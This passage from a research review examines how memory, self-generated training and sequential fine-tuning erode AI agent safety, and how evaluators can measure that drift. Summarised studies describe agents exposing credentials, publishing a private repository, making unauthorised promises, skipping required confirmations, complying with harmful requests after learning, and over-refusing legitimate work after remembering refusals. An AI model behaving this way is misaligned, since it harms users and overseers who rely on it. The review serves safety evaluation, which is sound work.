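The experiments so far test whether an agent does something it should refuse or handle differently. Memory can also change how an agent carries out a legitimate request. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examines the settings that agents choose when they call a tool. In one example, the agent remembers that its user likes to skim novels. When the user asks it to merge a large product catalogue at work, it sets the data check to "quick" instead of "comprehensive".

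Their benchmark has 105 scenarios, three for each pairing of five personal traits, such as impatience or thrift, with seven professional fields, such as healthcare and finance. Each scenario has a set P* of critical settings. The researchers ran every model with no memories about the user's preferences, with neutral memories, and with memories that reflect the trait. They then counted the critical settings that had moved from their no-memory value to a worse one. If D is the set of those that moved, the degradation rate is

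r = |D| / |P*|.

For example, if two of four critical settings get worse, r is 0.5. The drift is the difference between the rate with trait memories and the rate with neutral ones, which excludes changes that any memory would cause. Scoring used a fixed rule rather than a language model judge.

All eight models drifted, with degradation rates of 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories and 0.38 to 0.83 with trait memories. These are worst-case figures because, for each scenario, a language model rewrote the memories and the task over up to four attempts to maximise drift in GPT-5.2, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring attempt. Some memories also shared words with the tool's settings. When Dabas and colleagues swapped memories between scenarios to remove this overlap, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 85% of its drift and GPT-5.4 kept 41%.

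Real tools also have this weakness. An automatic scan of 6,062 publicly available tools flagged 608 as having settings that could drift in this way. The researchers then tried to induce drift in 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools, and succeeded with 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the unflagged ones. In one case, the agent made a private code repository public, exposing software subject to US health-privacy rules.

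The software that stores an agent's memories may make this worse. The three widely used memory frameworks that the researchers tested often dropped the personal context when they stored a preference, so a remark about novels could become a general instruction to be quick. A probe set of harmful requests would miss this problem, because the invoice assistant could still refuse every fraudulent invoice while skipping a check on honest ones because its user dislikes waiting.

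### Training on the agent's own output

The evidence is more divided when learning changes the model's weights. Shao and colleagues tested Absolute-Zero, a method in which one model invents coding problems and then solves them. They trained two models with about 7 billion weights for 200 steps and measured the share of safe responses to harmful requests every 10 steps. That share drifted down throughout training, although the published curves are smoothed and would hide small jumps. Brief safety training afterwards raised the rate for one model trained with this method from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its rate before Absolute-Zero training.

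One of the two was a base model, which had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, as chat assistants are, so it had less safety to lose than a commercial product. But a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with that training also became less safe after learning from tasks it had generated. A computer-use agent that practised on its own failures began to carry out harmful instructions it had previously refused and to click on phishing sites it had avoided. Shao and colleagues compare this to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an old ability through new training.

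*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports the opposite result for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether each answer is correct. Models trained this way reasoned better and stayed as safe as before. Absolute-Zero also takes its rewards from automatic checks, so the type of reward cannot explain the disagreement. Absolute-Zero's models choose their own problems, which may contribute to the difference.

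*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) reports a much larger loss of safety with another method. In self-distillation, a model serves as its own teacher. The teacher receives a prompt with an added cue, the student receives the prompt alone, and training moves the student's word probabilities towards the teacher's. The updated student then becomes the next teacher. The training used 20 harmful requests that the models had initially refused or answered safely, with harmless cues such as the word "Excellent". On a separate set of 440 unsafe requests, Qwen3 14B complied with 31% before training and 97% after. In another version, a simulated user praised the model's refusals, and compliance still rose to as much as 64%. The 97% and 64% figures come from the stage of training when the models scored worst for safety,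 so they too are a worst case.

Training on ordinary work, in the form of randomly generated harmless prompts, did not make the models less safe. Harmless prompts did so only when the researchers selected them by calculating which ones would push the model towards unsafe answers. With these selected prompts, Qwen3 14B's compliance reached 53% in one variant and 83% in another. But deployed assistants also receive some harmful requests, and mixing random harmless prompts with harmful ones did not prevent the loss of safety. A developer that trains a model on its own conversations therefore cannot assume that the refusals in them are safe to train on.

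### New tools and rearranged workflows

An agent that writes its own tools may reuse a flawed one in a task where the flaw matters. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the first task was to unpack an archive, and the agent could write a tool to do it. In the second, the archive might contain a file path designed to overwrite system files. Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. There is no matching figure for agents that write new code each time, so it is unclear how much reusing tools contributed.

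Their test of downloaded tools has the same limitation. It shows how an agent could acquire a dangerous tool, but not that the agent becomes more careless as it learns. They hid malicious code in popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The most careful of six models refused only 7.28% of the time, and 69.0% of the time when the prompt told it to assess safety first.

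Workflows did become less safe. AFlow searches for the sequence of steps that performs best on a set of tasks. After 20 rounds of optimisation on harmless programming problems, the refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. No step in the optimised workflow looked harmful. The model wrote three answers, and a final step selected from them, often favouring the most detailed.

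Simple probability may account for much of this. If each of the three answers had an independent 36.3% chance of being a refusal, all three would be refusals 4.8% of the time (0.363³), which is close to the measured 5.6%. Answers to the same request are not independent, so the close match may be partly luck. Still, a step that selects for detailed answers will tend to discard refusals, and testing the model alone would not detect this because the model hasn't changed.

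### Experiments in which safety held or improved

In *TAME*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of memory depends on the kind of work. They let agents build up memories in science, mathematics, programming and tool use, then froze the memory at each stage and tested it. Their trust score is the share of test cases in which the agent meets whichever standards of safety, robustness, truthfulness, privacy and fairness apply to the domain.

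GPT-5.2's score with ReasoningBank, the memory system that Zhao and colleagues used for their continuously learning agents, fell most in tool use, from 75.8% to 58.1%. It fell slightly in science (81.3% to 79.8%) and mathematics (69.0% to 67.3%), and barely changed in programming (84.6% to 84.4%). With a different memory system, its science score rose from 71.4% to 78.2%.

The large fall was in the domain where the stored experience consists of actions, as one would expect if agents learn to act from their notes. But with a third memory system, the tool-use score rose slightly, from 61.1% to 64.4%, so the memory's design also matters. An evaluator can't assume that a result for one memory system applies to another, even with the same model.

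The results in *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also can't be blamed on harmless experience alone, because the agents learned from malicious tasks too. The study tested 21 combinations of an agent and a method for learning skills. Each agent worked through nine malicious tasks and nine related harmless ones, in alternating blocks. It then did three harmless tasks in a new session, keeping only its skills. All 21 combinations had saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the new session. For example, one agent could learn from a malicious request to set up a project so that it sends password files to an outside address, and then do the same for a user who only wanted a standard setup.

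Replacing the malicious tasks with harmless ones lowered the average rate of harm in the new session from 13.1% to 1.5%. A separate set of runs fits this result less well, because two of the combinations averaged 16.0% harm before any malicious task, compared with 35.3% after three. Overall, though, agents that had learned only from harmless work rarely did harm during later harmless work.

This is consistent with the rise in attack success, because Mao and colleagues gave the trained agents harmless requests, while Zhao and colleagues used harmful ones. An agent may handle its usual work as safely as before and still have become easier to misuse.

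### Remembered refusals and over-refusal

An agent that learns to act from notes about completed tasks might also learn to refuse from notes about refused ones. Zhao and colleagues tested this by mixing 50 harmful tasks into the agents' experience. When the only harmful tasks in memory were ones the agent had carried out, GPT-4o's attack success rate kept rising. When memory included refusals, with or without completed harmful tasks, the rate rose much less. But the agent also completed noticeably fewer harmless tasks because it refused acceptable requests, a problem called over-refusal. For example, the invoice assistant might remember rejecting a fake invoice from an unknown supplier and then reject a genuine one because that supplier is new too.

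Other remedies also have drawbacks, though these vary. Zhang and colleagues added a checker that examines each action before the agent takes it. For Qwen3-30B with skills, the checker cut the unsafe action rate on AgentHarm from 30.7% to 6.9%. It also lowered accuracy on harmless tasks from 79.0% to 71.9%, which is still above the 69.2% the model achieved with neither skills nor checker. In the household tests, the unsafe action rate was still 44.0% with the checker.

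Mao and colleagues tried removing unsafe steps from skills and retiring skills that had caused harm. In the new session, harm fell from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the share of harmless tasks completed also fell, from 53.3% to 40.7%. A second version accepted a repair only if the skill still worked on a small set of harmless tasks. With this check, harm was 5.3% and completion was 52.0%, so most of the drop in completion was avoidable.

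A simple instruction to treat memories as references to think about, not as rules, raised SE-Agent's refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still well below the 99.4% measured before it had any memories. Chen and colleagues' survey of 683 papers found little evidence on what happens when a repaired agent resumes learning, so how long any of these repairs lasts is largely unknown.

### From attack success to harm in use

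An attack success rate applies only to harmful requests, and most users make few or none. GPT-4o's rate on BrowserART rose by 13 percentage points. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, that increase adds 13 harmful acts per million requests. The number would be zero in an office where nobody asks for anything harmful, and could be much higher for a public service that attracts criminals. Tool drift affects ordinary requests too, but the researchers selected their scenarios to produce as much of it as possible. Neither kind of figure estimates harm in actual use, and none of these experiments followed a product with real users.

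Language models also did most of the judging. In the study of malicious skills, three people checked a sample of 450 runs. One of the automated judges agreed with their majority verdict 93.56% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other. An error rate of 6% is acceptable when measuring a change of 20 points, but it makes a change of six points, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5's on BrowserART, harder to trust. If the judge makes the same mistakes before and after learning, some of the errors cancel out when the two scores are compared.

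The models tested are another reason for caution. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the November 2026 experiment used small models. The newest large models in these tests, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, appear only in the study of tool drift. Newer models may start with a lower rate of unsafe behaviour, but it isn't clear that they would lose less of their safety as they learn. On BrowserART, Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at less than half of GPT-4o's attack success rate, but both rates rose by about 35% of their starting value.

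Finally, researchers selected the practice tasks from benchmarks and fixed their order, whereas an agent in use receives whatever tasks its users give it. More realistic sequences of tasks make it harder to identify why an agent's behaviour changed. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), unsafe behaviour increased over time even in agents without memory, because the tasks themselves were changing.

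## How can an evaluator separate change in the agent from change in its inputs?

When an agent fails more often in October than it did in January, it may have learned something harmful, or people may have started sending it harder work. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues demonstrate the problem in *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026). They ran an email agent on 1,867 emails from a mailbox at Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The emails date from January 2000 to August 2001. Over that period, traffic surged and the subjects became more sensitive. An automated judge counted violations in the agent's replies, such as leaking private information or making a commitment without authority.

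The running total of violations rose both for the agent with memory and for an agent without memory, which treated every email as its first and so could not have learned anything. Al-Tawaha and colleagues attribute this shared trend to the changing emails, although a running total can only rise. Across the mailboxes they compared, agents with memory had more violations than agents without, so memory probably did some harm. The totals can't show whether that harm grew as the memory filled, because the emails were changing at the same time.

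### Fixed probes and a run without memory

To find out, the researchers kept the test inputs the same and varied how much the agent had stored:

1. Reset the agent and replay the first L interactions, so that its memory fills as it would in use.
2. Save a copy of the memory.
3. Give the agent a fixed probe set, letting it read the memory but not write to it.
4. Run each probe again with the same model and settings but no memory.
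5. Count a violation as memory-induced only if the reply with memory is unsafe, the reply without memory is safe, and the unsafe content matches something the agent retrieved.

The memory-induced violation rate, q(L), is the share of probes that meet all the conditions in step 5. Repeating the procedure for larger values of L gives a curve of q(L) against L. The probes are the same at every L, so a rise in the curve cannot be due to harder probes.

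Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested eight memory architectures at checkpoints every 200 interactions, with 40 probes at each. They used Enron mailboxes and two synthetic streams of about 4,000 messages each, one from a medical practice and one from a university registrar. On the synthetic streams, systems that searched widely through old material reached rates of about 0.3 to 0.5. The rate for short-term memory, which returns only the latest items, stayed flat, often between 0.1 and 0.2. Rates on Enron were lower but also tended to rise. With 40 probes, a rate of 0.3 has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so a difference between neighbouring checkpoints is weak evidence of change on its own.

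Summaries can cause violations that no single stored message would. In one example, the agent handled two emails offering severance pay, £15,000 to one employee and £25,000 to another. Its memory condensed them into a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, a figure that appeared in neither email.

The published rates are probably too high. A human annotator checked 855 pairs of replies and confirmed only 81 of the 161 cases labelled memory-induced, but found none that the automatic procedure had missed. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that these errors raise the whole curve equally and so can't create a trend. That is doubtful for one kind of error, in which the judge mistakes a person's own data for somebody else's. The more the agent stores about a person, the more often it can repeat that person's data and trigger this error.

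The rate also counts only the violations that memory causes, not those it prevents. Memory can prevent a violation by, for instance, reminding the agent of a confidentiality rule. If memory causes violations on six of 40 probes and prevents them on four, q is 0.15, but the overall violation rate has risen by only 0.05. An evaluator who wants the net effect should report both counts.

### More memory or different memory?

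The curves might depend on the order in which the agent received its emails as well as on how many it had stored. Al-Tawaha and colleagues therefore shuffled the emails, first in blocks of 50 and then one by one. The upward trend largely remained, so they conclude that accumulated content matters more than order. Order still mattered for some designs, such as MemTree, which files memories in a tree of summaries. Its rate dropped substantially when the emails were fully shuffled.

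A longer email history also includes later emails, which may be more sensitive. Reordering a given set of emails does not rule out this explanation for a change in behaviour. To separate the effect of the number of emails from the effect of when they were sent, an evaluator can draw short and long histories at random from the whole stream.

The researchers varied the amount of surrounding text more directly on OpenClaw and SecLaw, two platforms for agents that work inside a user's computer. Each of 20 probes used a workflow note that the agent had saved earlier and that could lead it to expose passwords or other credentials. The researchers surrounded the note with 0, 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 tokens of harmless developer conversations. They planted unique strings as credentials, so a program could detect leaks by searching the agent's replies, files and logs, without a language model judge.

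Violation rates rose with the amount of memory in all seven combinations of model and platform tested. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the steepest rise and Claude Opus 4.6 the smallest. GPT-5.4's rate levelled off at 0.10 on OpenClaw but reached 0.30 on SecLaw, so a model's result on one platform may not apply on another.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that a large memory distracts the agent from its safety instructions, and that routine talk of configurations and services makes handling credentials seem normal. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because the added text was both long and about computing. Testing equally long text about an unrelated subject, such as gardening, would help separate them.

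### Placebo memories

Like a drug trial without a placebo, a run without memory doesn't isolate the effect being tested. Removing the memory takes away its contents, but it also shortens the prompt and removes any sign that the agent knows its user. Zhao and colleagues' length-matched prompts addressed one of these problems, the change in length.

Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, used a placebo. Six recent models answered questions about the US midterm elections from a fixed set of search results. Some had a one-sentence memory that the user liked a particular publisher, and others had a memory that the user kept a houseplant on their desk. With the publisher memory, the share of answers that cited that publisher among their first three sources rose by 33 to 39 percentage points. The houseplant memory had no detectable effect on average. The change therefore came from what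 the memory said about the user rather than from the presence of a memory.

The placebo should also be about as long as the real memory. *VibeMemBench* (2026) gave coding agents a short passage about dumplings, the weather and a sleeping cat, but did not match its length to the real memories. The share of software problems the agents solved fell by 0.7 to 3.4 percentage points, which could be chance. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) made a stricter comparison by stopping agents in the middle of a task and continuing from the same point with the notes in their memory intact, erased, or replaced by equally long notes from another task. Erasing the notes cut success by 14.1 percentage points on average, and replacing them cut it by 11.5, so notes of the same length were a poor substitute for the right ones.

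An evaluator can find where a change arises by comparing how an agent behaves when given the same experience in two forms. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents do minor coding chores for users who told them to stop asking for confirmation. They then gave the agents high-stakes tasks in new sessions with no memory, a transcript of the chore, or the agent's own note about it. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check less than 1% of the time. They did so 10% to 60% of the time with transcripts and 35% to 81% of the time with notes.

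Rewriting the notes would not fully solve the problem, since the transcripts also had an effect. But many of the notes were broader than what the user had said, with permission for one clean-up recorded as a standing rule. Liang and colleagues designed the tasks to provoke such failures and tested mostly Claude models, so these rates are not estimates for ordinary use.

Evaluators can apply the same comparison to a single memory. *ConMem* (2026) runs an agent with and without one stored item on three tasks: one where the item is relevant, one where it should make no difference, and one where circumstances have changed and using it would be a mistake. If the invoice assistant remembers that small bills need no confirmation, the three tasks might be a €150 bill, a request to book a meeting room, and a €150 bill that arrives after the finance department has lowered the limit below €150.

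### Why violation-prone probes cannot give prevalence

Al-Tawaha and colleagues drew some probes at random from harmless inputs and others from inputs on which at least one memory architecture had produced a violation in a pilot run. Violation-prone probes make an effect easier to detect, since a probe that every agent handles safely at every checkpoint reveals no change. The researchers saw the same upward trend with the random probes, at lower rates.

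Suppose 200 of 10,000 emails are violation-prone, and the agent fails on 40% of those and none of the others. A probe set containing only violation-prone emails gives a failure rate of 40%, while the rate for the whole mailbox is 0.8%. To estimate the mailbox rate from the probe rate, the evaluator has to know how common violation-prone emails are and how often the agent fails on the rest. An evaluator who selects probes because the agent failed on them in a pilot will also include some on which it failed by chance and may not fail again.

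The selection of test cases can make a large difference to the results. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) reports that memory helped an agent in 36.0% of cases selected because the memory contained the answer, but in only 9.4% of randomly chosen cases. Evaluators should therefore track changes with sensitive probes but estimate how often failures occur from a random sample of current work.

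The same problem affects alarms. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that examines what the agent has retrieved and predicts violations before the agent replies. It caught 97.0% of violations on the medical stream and 98.4% on the registrar's. But its F1 scores, which combine the share of violations caught (recall) with the share of alarms that are correct (precision), were only 0.692 and 0.573. These scores imply that roughly half the alarms on the medical stream were false, and about 60% on the registrar's.

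Precision would be lower still where violations are rarer. If 30% of the medical probes led to violations, the monitor must have raised an alarm on about 35% of the safe ones. If its error rates stayed the same but violations occurred in only 1% of emails, about 3% of its alarms would be correct. That might be acceptable if an alarm only makes the agent answer without memory, but not if a person has to investigate each one.

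### Splitting a rise in failures between agent and inputs

Switching off memory reveals nothing about changes to an agent's weights. To measure those, an evaluator needs a reference checkpoint, an earlier version of the agent saved for comparison. Testing both versions on both periods' inputs gives four failure rates. Suppose they are as follows:

| | January inputs | October inputs |
|---|---|---|
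| January's agent | 2% | 5% |
| October's agent | 3% | 6% |

The firm's records contain only the 2% for January and the 6% for October, a rise of four percentage points. To get the other two figures, the evaluator runs January's snapshot on October's inputs, which gives 5%, and October's agent on January's inputs, which gives 3%. The change in inputs adds three points whichever agent handles them (5 − 2 and 6 − 3). The change in the agent adds one point on either set of inputs (3 − 2 and 6 − 5). So three of the four points come from the inputs and one from the agent.

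Demographers have split differences between populations in this way since the 1950s. Koh (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups*, gives a version that works with any predictive model. It switches the model and the inputs in both possible orders and averages the results:

agent effect = ½[(3 − 2) + (6 − 5)] = 1

input effect = ½[(5 − 2) + (6 − 3)] = 3

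The order of the changes makes no difference here because the two effects are additive. Suppose instead that October's agent fails on 9% of October's inputs, perhaps because it has learned a shortcut that is mostly harmless on English invoices but dangerous on Polish ones. The total rise is then seven points. Changing the inputs first attributes three points to the inputs and four to the agent, while changing the agent first attributes six to the inputs and one to the agent.

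The extra three points are an interaction, which appears only when the new agent handles the new inputs. Koh's average divides it equally, giving 4.5 points to the inputs and 2.5 to the agent. This convention is reasonable, but it can mislead a firm deciding what to do. Restoring January's agent would cut the October failure rate from 9% to 5%, a drop of four points rather than the 2.5 attributed to the agent. Evaluators should therefore publish all four rates so that readers can calculate the comparison they need.

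Detecting a small difference takes a large sample. An evaluator would need about 3,800 separate inputs for each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3%. Giving both agents the same inputs usually reduces this number, because some inputs are hard for both. Detecting an interaction takes more data, because its estimate includes the sampling error of all four rates.

The four rates must also use the same definition of failure. If the finance department changed its payment limit in June, the evaluator can score every response under both the old rule and the new one. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) splits a fixed model's loss of accuracy into a part due to different inputs and a part due to a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. It compares the old and new relations only on inputs that occur in both periods. If Polish invoices first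 arrived in October, the earlier data cannot show how the firm would have wanted them handled in January.

The agent may still be responsible for the three points attributed to its inputs, because its own behaviour can make those inputs worse. Replaying old inputs is also harder for conversations than for invoices, because users in October were replying to October's agent, and January's agent would have prompted different replies.

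### Keeping the test from changing the agent

If an agent can learn during a test, the probes become part of its history. Running 40 probes after every 200 interactions would add 800 entries to its memory over 4,000 interactions, so one-sixth of all the entries would come from the evaluator. Learning therefore has to stop during the probes. Liang and colleagues removed the tool for writing memories, but removing a tool may change how an agent approaches a task. Another option is to test an unmodified copy of the agent and delete it afterwards.

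Evaluators should also keep some probes unseen. Developers who know which probes an agent failed will try to fix those failures, and the agent may then improve on the probe set more than it does elsewhere. Evaluators can simply write one large pool of probes, divide it at random, and use a new part at each date alongside the old probes. Running the reference checkpoint on the new part shows whether those probes happen to be easier than the old ones.

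A supplier that provides the model over the internet can change it without notice. Hagar's testing software can run trials in random order, which makes such a change less likely to affect one condition more than another. It also records both the model requested and the model the supplier reports using. For a comparison across months, the evaluator should run the old and new agents on the same days. If the supplier has withdrawn January's model, the firm cannot run January's agent on October's inputs, so it cannot separate the two causes this way.

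### Rankings that reverse with length of use

A comparison of two memory systems can also go out of date, even if neither design changes. In July 2026, *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) tested how well several systems recalled facts about six synthetic users over nine weeks of chats and emails. The same model answered the questions for every system. One system, the curated map, is a size-limited summary that a language model edits and prunes. Another, the graph, stores facts and their sources without a size limit.

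Correct answers (%) by length of history, as measured by Spencer:

| Memory system | Week 3 | Week 6 | Week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated map | 81.2 | 79.6 | 78.4 |
| Graph | 75.9 | 79.0 | 90.4 |

A buyer who compared the map and the graph after three weeks would have chosen the map, but by week nine it was 12 points behind. The map had discarded old material to stay within its limit. On questions about the earliest events, its accuracy fell from 96.3% to 72.2%, while the graph's rose from 94.4% to 100%. When Spencer gave the model the complete history instead, it answered 160 of 162 such questions correctly, so the age of the facts did not explain the map's decline.

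The ranking reversed for four of the six users. For the other two, the graph was already slightly ahead at week three. Between weeks three and nine, the graph gained 37 points relative to the map for one user and nothing for another. With so few users, the statistical evidence is limited (p = 0.063), although it was stronger when a different model judged the same answers (p = 0.031). An evaluator who tested only one history could have found a large reversal or none. Repeating the questions makes the result for that history more precise but gives no information about other users, so evaluators need several instances with different histories.

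Spencer measured recall, which can conflict with safety. In experiments by Al-Tawaha and colleagues, violations tended to rise faster in architectures that kept and searched old material, while short-term memory stayed comparatively safe because it returned so little. The system that best remembers a client after nine weeks may therefore also be more likely to mention that client to someone else. Spencer did not compare the memory systems on leaks between clients, so it is unknown whether their rankings would reverse in the same way.

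Because results depend so much on length of use, a safety report should state the agent's exposure before the test: how many interactions it had, over what period, on what kinds of task, and how much it had stored in memory. These measures are not interchangeable. Al-Tawaha and colleagues measured exposure in interactions for the office assistants and in tokens of memory for the OpenClaw agents, so the two sets of curves can't be plotted on the same axis. If a report states exposure, a firm whose assistants have each handled 10,000 emails can see that a test ending at 4,000 doesn't cover them.

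## What do the standard measures of continual learning show, and what do they miss?

A firm that updates its invoice assistant several times has several versions to compare, usually on more than one task. Researchers in continual learning put such results in a table with a row for each version and a column for each task. They have mainly used this table to measure catastrophic forgetting, which happens because a neural network uses the same weights for all its tasks. Adjusting the weights for Polish invoices can make the network worse at English ones.

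### The score table

Write Q(i, j) for the score on task j after learning stage i, where the learner trains on task 1 at stage 1, on task 2 at stage 2, and so on. Higher scores are better. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, introduced this table and summarised it with three measures. For T tasks, they are:

- Average final score: (1/T) Σ Q(T, j), the mean of the last row.
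- Backward transfer: the mean of Q(T, j) − Q(j, j) over every task except the last. It compares the final score on a task with the score just after the learner trained on it.
- Forward transfer: the mean of Q(j−1, j) − bⱼ over every task except the first, where bⱼ is the score of an untrained network. It measures how much earlier tasks helped with a task the learner had not yet reached.

Catastrophic forgetting appears as large negative backward transfer.

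*Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) defines forgetting differently, as the learner's best past score on a task minus its current one. In the paper's example, a learner scores 0.7 on its first task just after training, then 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 after the next three stages. Backward transfer for that task is −0.2, but forgetting is 0.3, because the learner had improved before it got worse. The paper also measures intransigence, the failure to learn new tasks, as the gap between the learner's score on a task it has just learned and the score of a model trained on all the data at once. A learner that hardly changes will forget little, and intransigence measures how far this holds it back on new tasks.

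All these measures depend on when the tests take place. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) reports that models trained with several leading methods lost much of their performance on old tasks when they started a new one, and often recovered it later. Tests at the end of each stage miss this temporary drop, called the "stability gap". The drop does little harm if the developer releases only finished versions, but an agent that learns while in use would be serving people while its performance was down.

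### How a release can get worse without forgetting

Much of this research began with untrained networks, which had nothing to lose. A deployed agent already works, so the table needs a row 0 for the version in service. Suppose that version scores 0.90 on each of three tasks. The first update makes it careless at all of them, and the next two updates change nothing:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
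|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed version | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| After stage 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| After stage 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| After stage 3 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Backward transfer is ½[(0.80 − 0.80) + (0.80 − 0.80)], or zero, and so is forgetting as Chaudhry and colleagues define it. Yet the new release scores 0.10 lower than the deployed version on every task. Backward transfer measures change on task 2 only from stage 2 onward, after the drop has already happened.

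To see what it leaves out, split the total change on one task at the moment of learning:

Q(T, j) − Q(0, j) = [Q(j, j) − Q(0, j)] + [Q(T, j) − Q(j, j)].

Now average over all T tasks. The first bracket gives the average change from the deployed version to the moment of learning. The second bracket is zero for the last task, because no training follows it. For the other T − 1 tasks, the second brackets add up to (T − 1) times backward transfer. Dividing by T gives

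final change = average change at the moment of learning + ((T − 1)/T) × backward transfer.

In the example, the final change of −0.10 comes entirely from the first term. A report that gives only backward transfer omits that term, however large it is.

### Two driving planners after seven updates

*Continual Drive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) applied this identity to planners, the parts of self-driving systems that choose the car's path. Its benchmark, ContinualDrive, updates two planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, on recordings of real traffic. The recordings are grouped into seven kinds of scenario, such as waiting for pedestrians or standing in traffic, and each planner trains on one group at a time.

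The researchers compared four training methods. One adjusts all the weights, and another freezes them and trains small added modules called adapters. The other two also use adapters but are designed to protect earlier learning, either by replaying stored examples or by restricting the direction of each update. With each of two planners, the researchers ran every method twice in one order, using different random seeds, and once in the reverse order. This made 24 core runs.

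None of the 24 measurably improved on the deployed planner in closed-loop tests, in which a planner drives a simulated car for 20 seconds and its decisions affect the situations it faces next. Other results changed depending on how the researchers measured them.

In an open-loop test, the planner proposes a path and the evaluator measures its distance from the path the recorded driver took. By this measure, the final PlanTF was better than the deployed one in 6 of 12 runs, but its closed-loop score was lower in all 12. Open-loop tests did detect Diffusion Planner's worst collapses, so they are useful as a warning but unreliable as grounds for a release. Language models can also be tested either way. OpenAI's test, in which a new model wrote the next reply in old ChatGPT conversations, was open-loop because the user never responded to the new reply.

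The choice of reference checkpoint mattered just as much. Across PlanTF's 12 runs, the closed-loop score (0 to 1) on each group just after learning it was on average 0.130 below the deployed planner's. Backward transfer, measured from that later checkpoint, was −0.007, too small to distinguish from zero, while the final change from the deployed planner was −0.135. In the first set of runs, the first update alone accounted for between 44% and 93% of the loss measured just after learning, depending on the method. As in the three-task example, backward transfer for most groups was measured from a checkpoint after that first loss.

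Comparing each version with the one before it can be even more misleading. In one run, the last update to PlanTF raised its score by 0.179, but left it 0.150 below the score of the planner in service at the start.

Averaging over versions can also reverse a ranking. At the end of the first set of runs, the Diffusion Planner with all its weights retrained scored 0.220 higher than the one with only adapters trained. Averaged over all seven versions, it scored 0.054 lower, a borderline difference. The planner with adapters had driven well until its last update, which trained it on standing in traffic and cut its score by 0.468. The final score is the right measure if only the final version goes on the road, but if all seven do, the worst may matter most to passengers. Behdin and colleagues warn that long-run average reward can hide differences between agents when some failures are irreversible.

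Whether replay seemed worthwhile depended on task order. When the standing-in-traffic task came last, the Diffusion Planner with replay finished 0.510 ahead of the one with adapters alone. In reverse order, its lead was only 0.011, which could be chance. Standing in traffic then came first, before replay had any stored examples to use, so both planners collapsed and then recovered during later updates. Changing the task order altered the final rankings much more than changing the random seed did. A deployed agent encounters its tasks in only one order, which the evaluator usually can't know in advance.

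The evidence that updates fail to help is weaker than the evidence that verdicts depend on these choices. The main closed-loop comparison used only 56 scenarios, enough to reliably detect a change of about 0.17 for PlanTF and 0.14 for Diffusion Planner, so it could have missed a useful gain of 0.05. On a larger set of 630 scenarios, all eight final versions that Li and colleagues tested scored below the deployed planner, two of them by no more than about 0.03. Li and colleagues report no confidence intervals for that set. In another experiment, with a different kind of adapter, four runs ended above the deployed planner, by at most 0.022.

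The stream of updates was also simulated. The researchers sorted existing recordings by scenario type, whereas a fleet of cars would collect them in chronological order, with the types mixed. They trained PlanTF's "deployed" version themselves. Some scenario groups matched their names poorly. For example, the planners trained for picking up and dropping off passengers using only scenes from car parks.

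### Safety as a column in the table

*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats a model's original safety training as task 1 and a customer's later fine-tuning as task 2, so a loss of refusals counts as forgetting. An evaluator can also give each safety property, such as refusing fraudulent invoices or keeping salaries confidential, its own column in the table of scores. If the agent never trains on these properties after release, there is no "just learned" score to compare against, so the natural reference is the deployed version's score.

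Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, filled in such a column for two small open-weight models. They fine-tuned each on three harmless tasks (completing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions) in all six possible orders. After each stage, they measured the attack success rate on 240 harmful requests from a benchmark called HarmBench. The results for Llama-3-8B were as follows, in percent:

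| Order of tasks | Before | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, science | 5.8 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 43.3 |
| Science, summaries, code | 5.8 | 10.4 | 22.1 | 19.6 |
| Summaries, code, science | 5.8 | 28.7 | 30.4 | 52.1 |
| Code, science, summaries | 5.8 | 30.4 | 34.6 | 33.8 |
| Summaries, science, code | 5.8 | 28.7 | 38.8 | 24.6 |
| Science, code, summaries | 5.8 | 10.4 | 22.1 | 27.9 |

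Every order left the model less safe, but the final rate ranged from 19.6% to 52.1%. Science questions raised the rate by less than five points when they came first and by about 22 when they followed summaries and code. Testing each task on its own would not have predicted the result of the sequence. The rate for the other model, Mistral-7B, rose from 52.1% to an average of 68.7%.

The usual measures gave little sign of this. Average forgetting on the three work tasks was at most 2.3 points, and the models were far better at those tasks than before training. In the fourth order in the table, even a safety test could have been falsely reassuring if it compared the model only with the previous version, because the last update slightly lowered attack success. The model was still 28 points worse than at the start.

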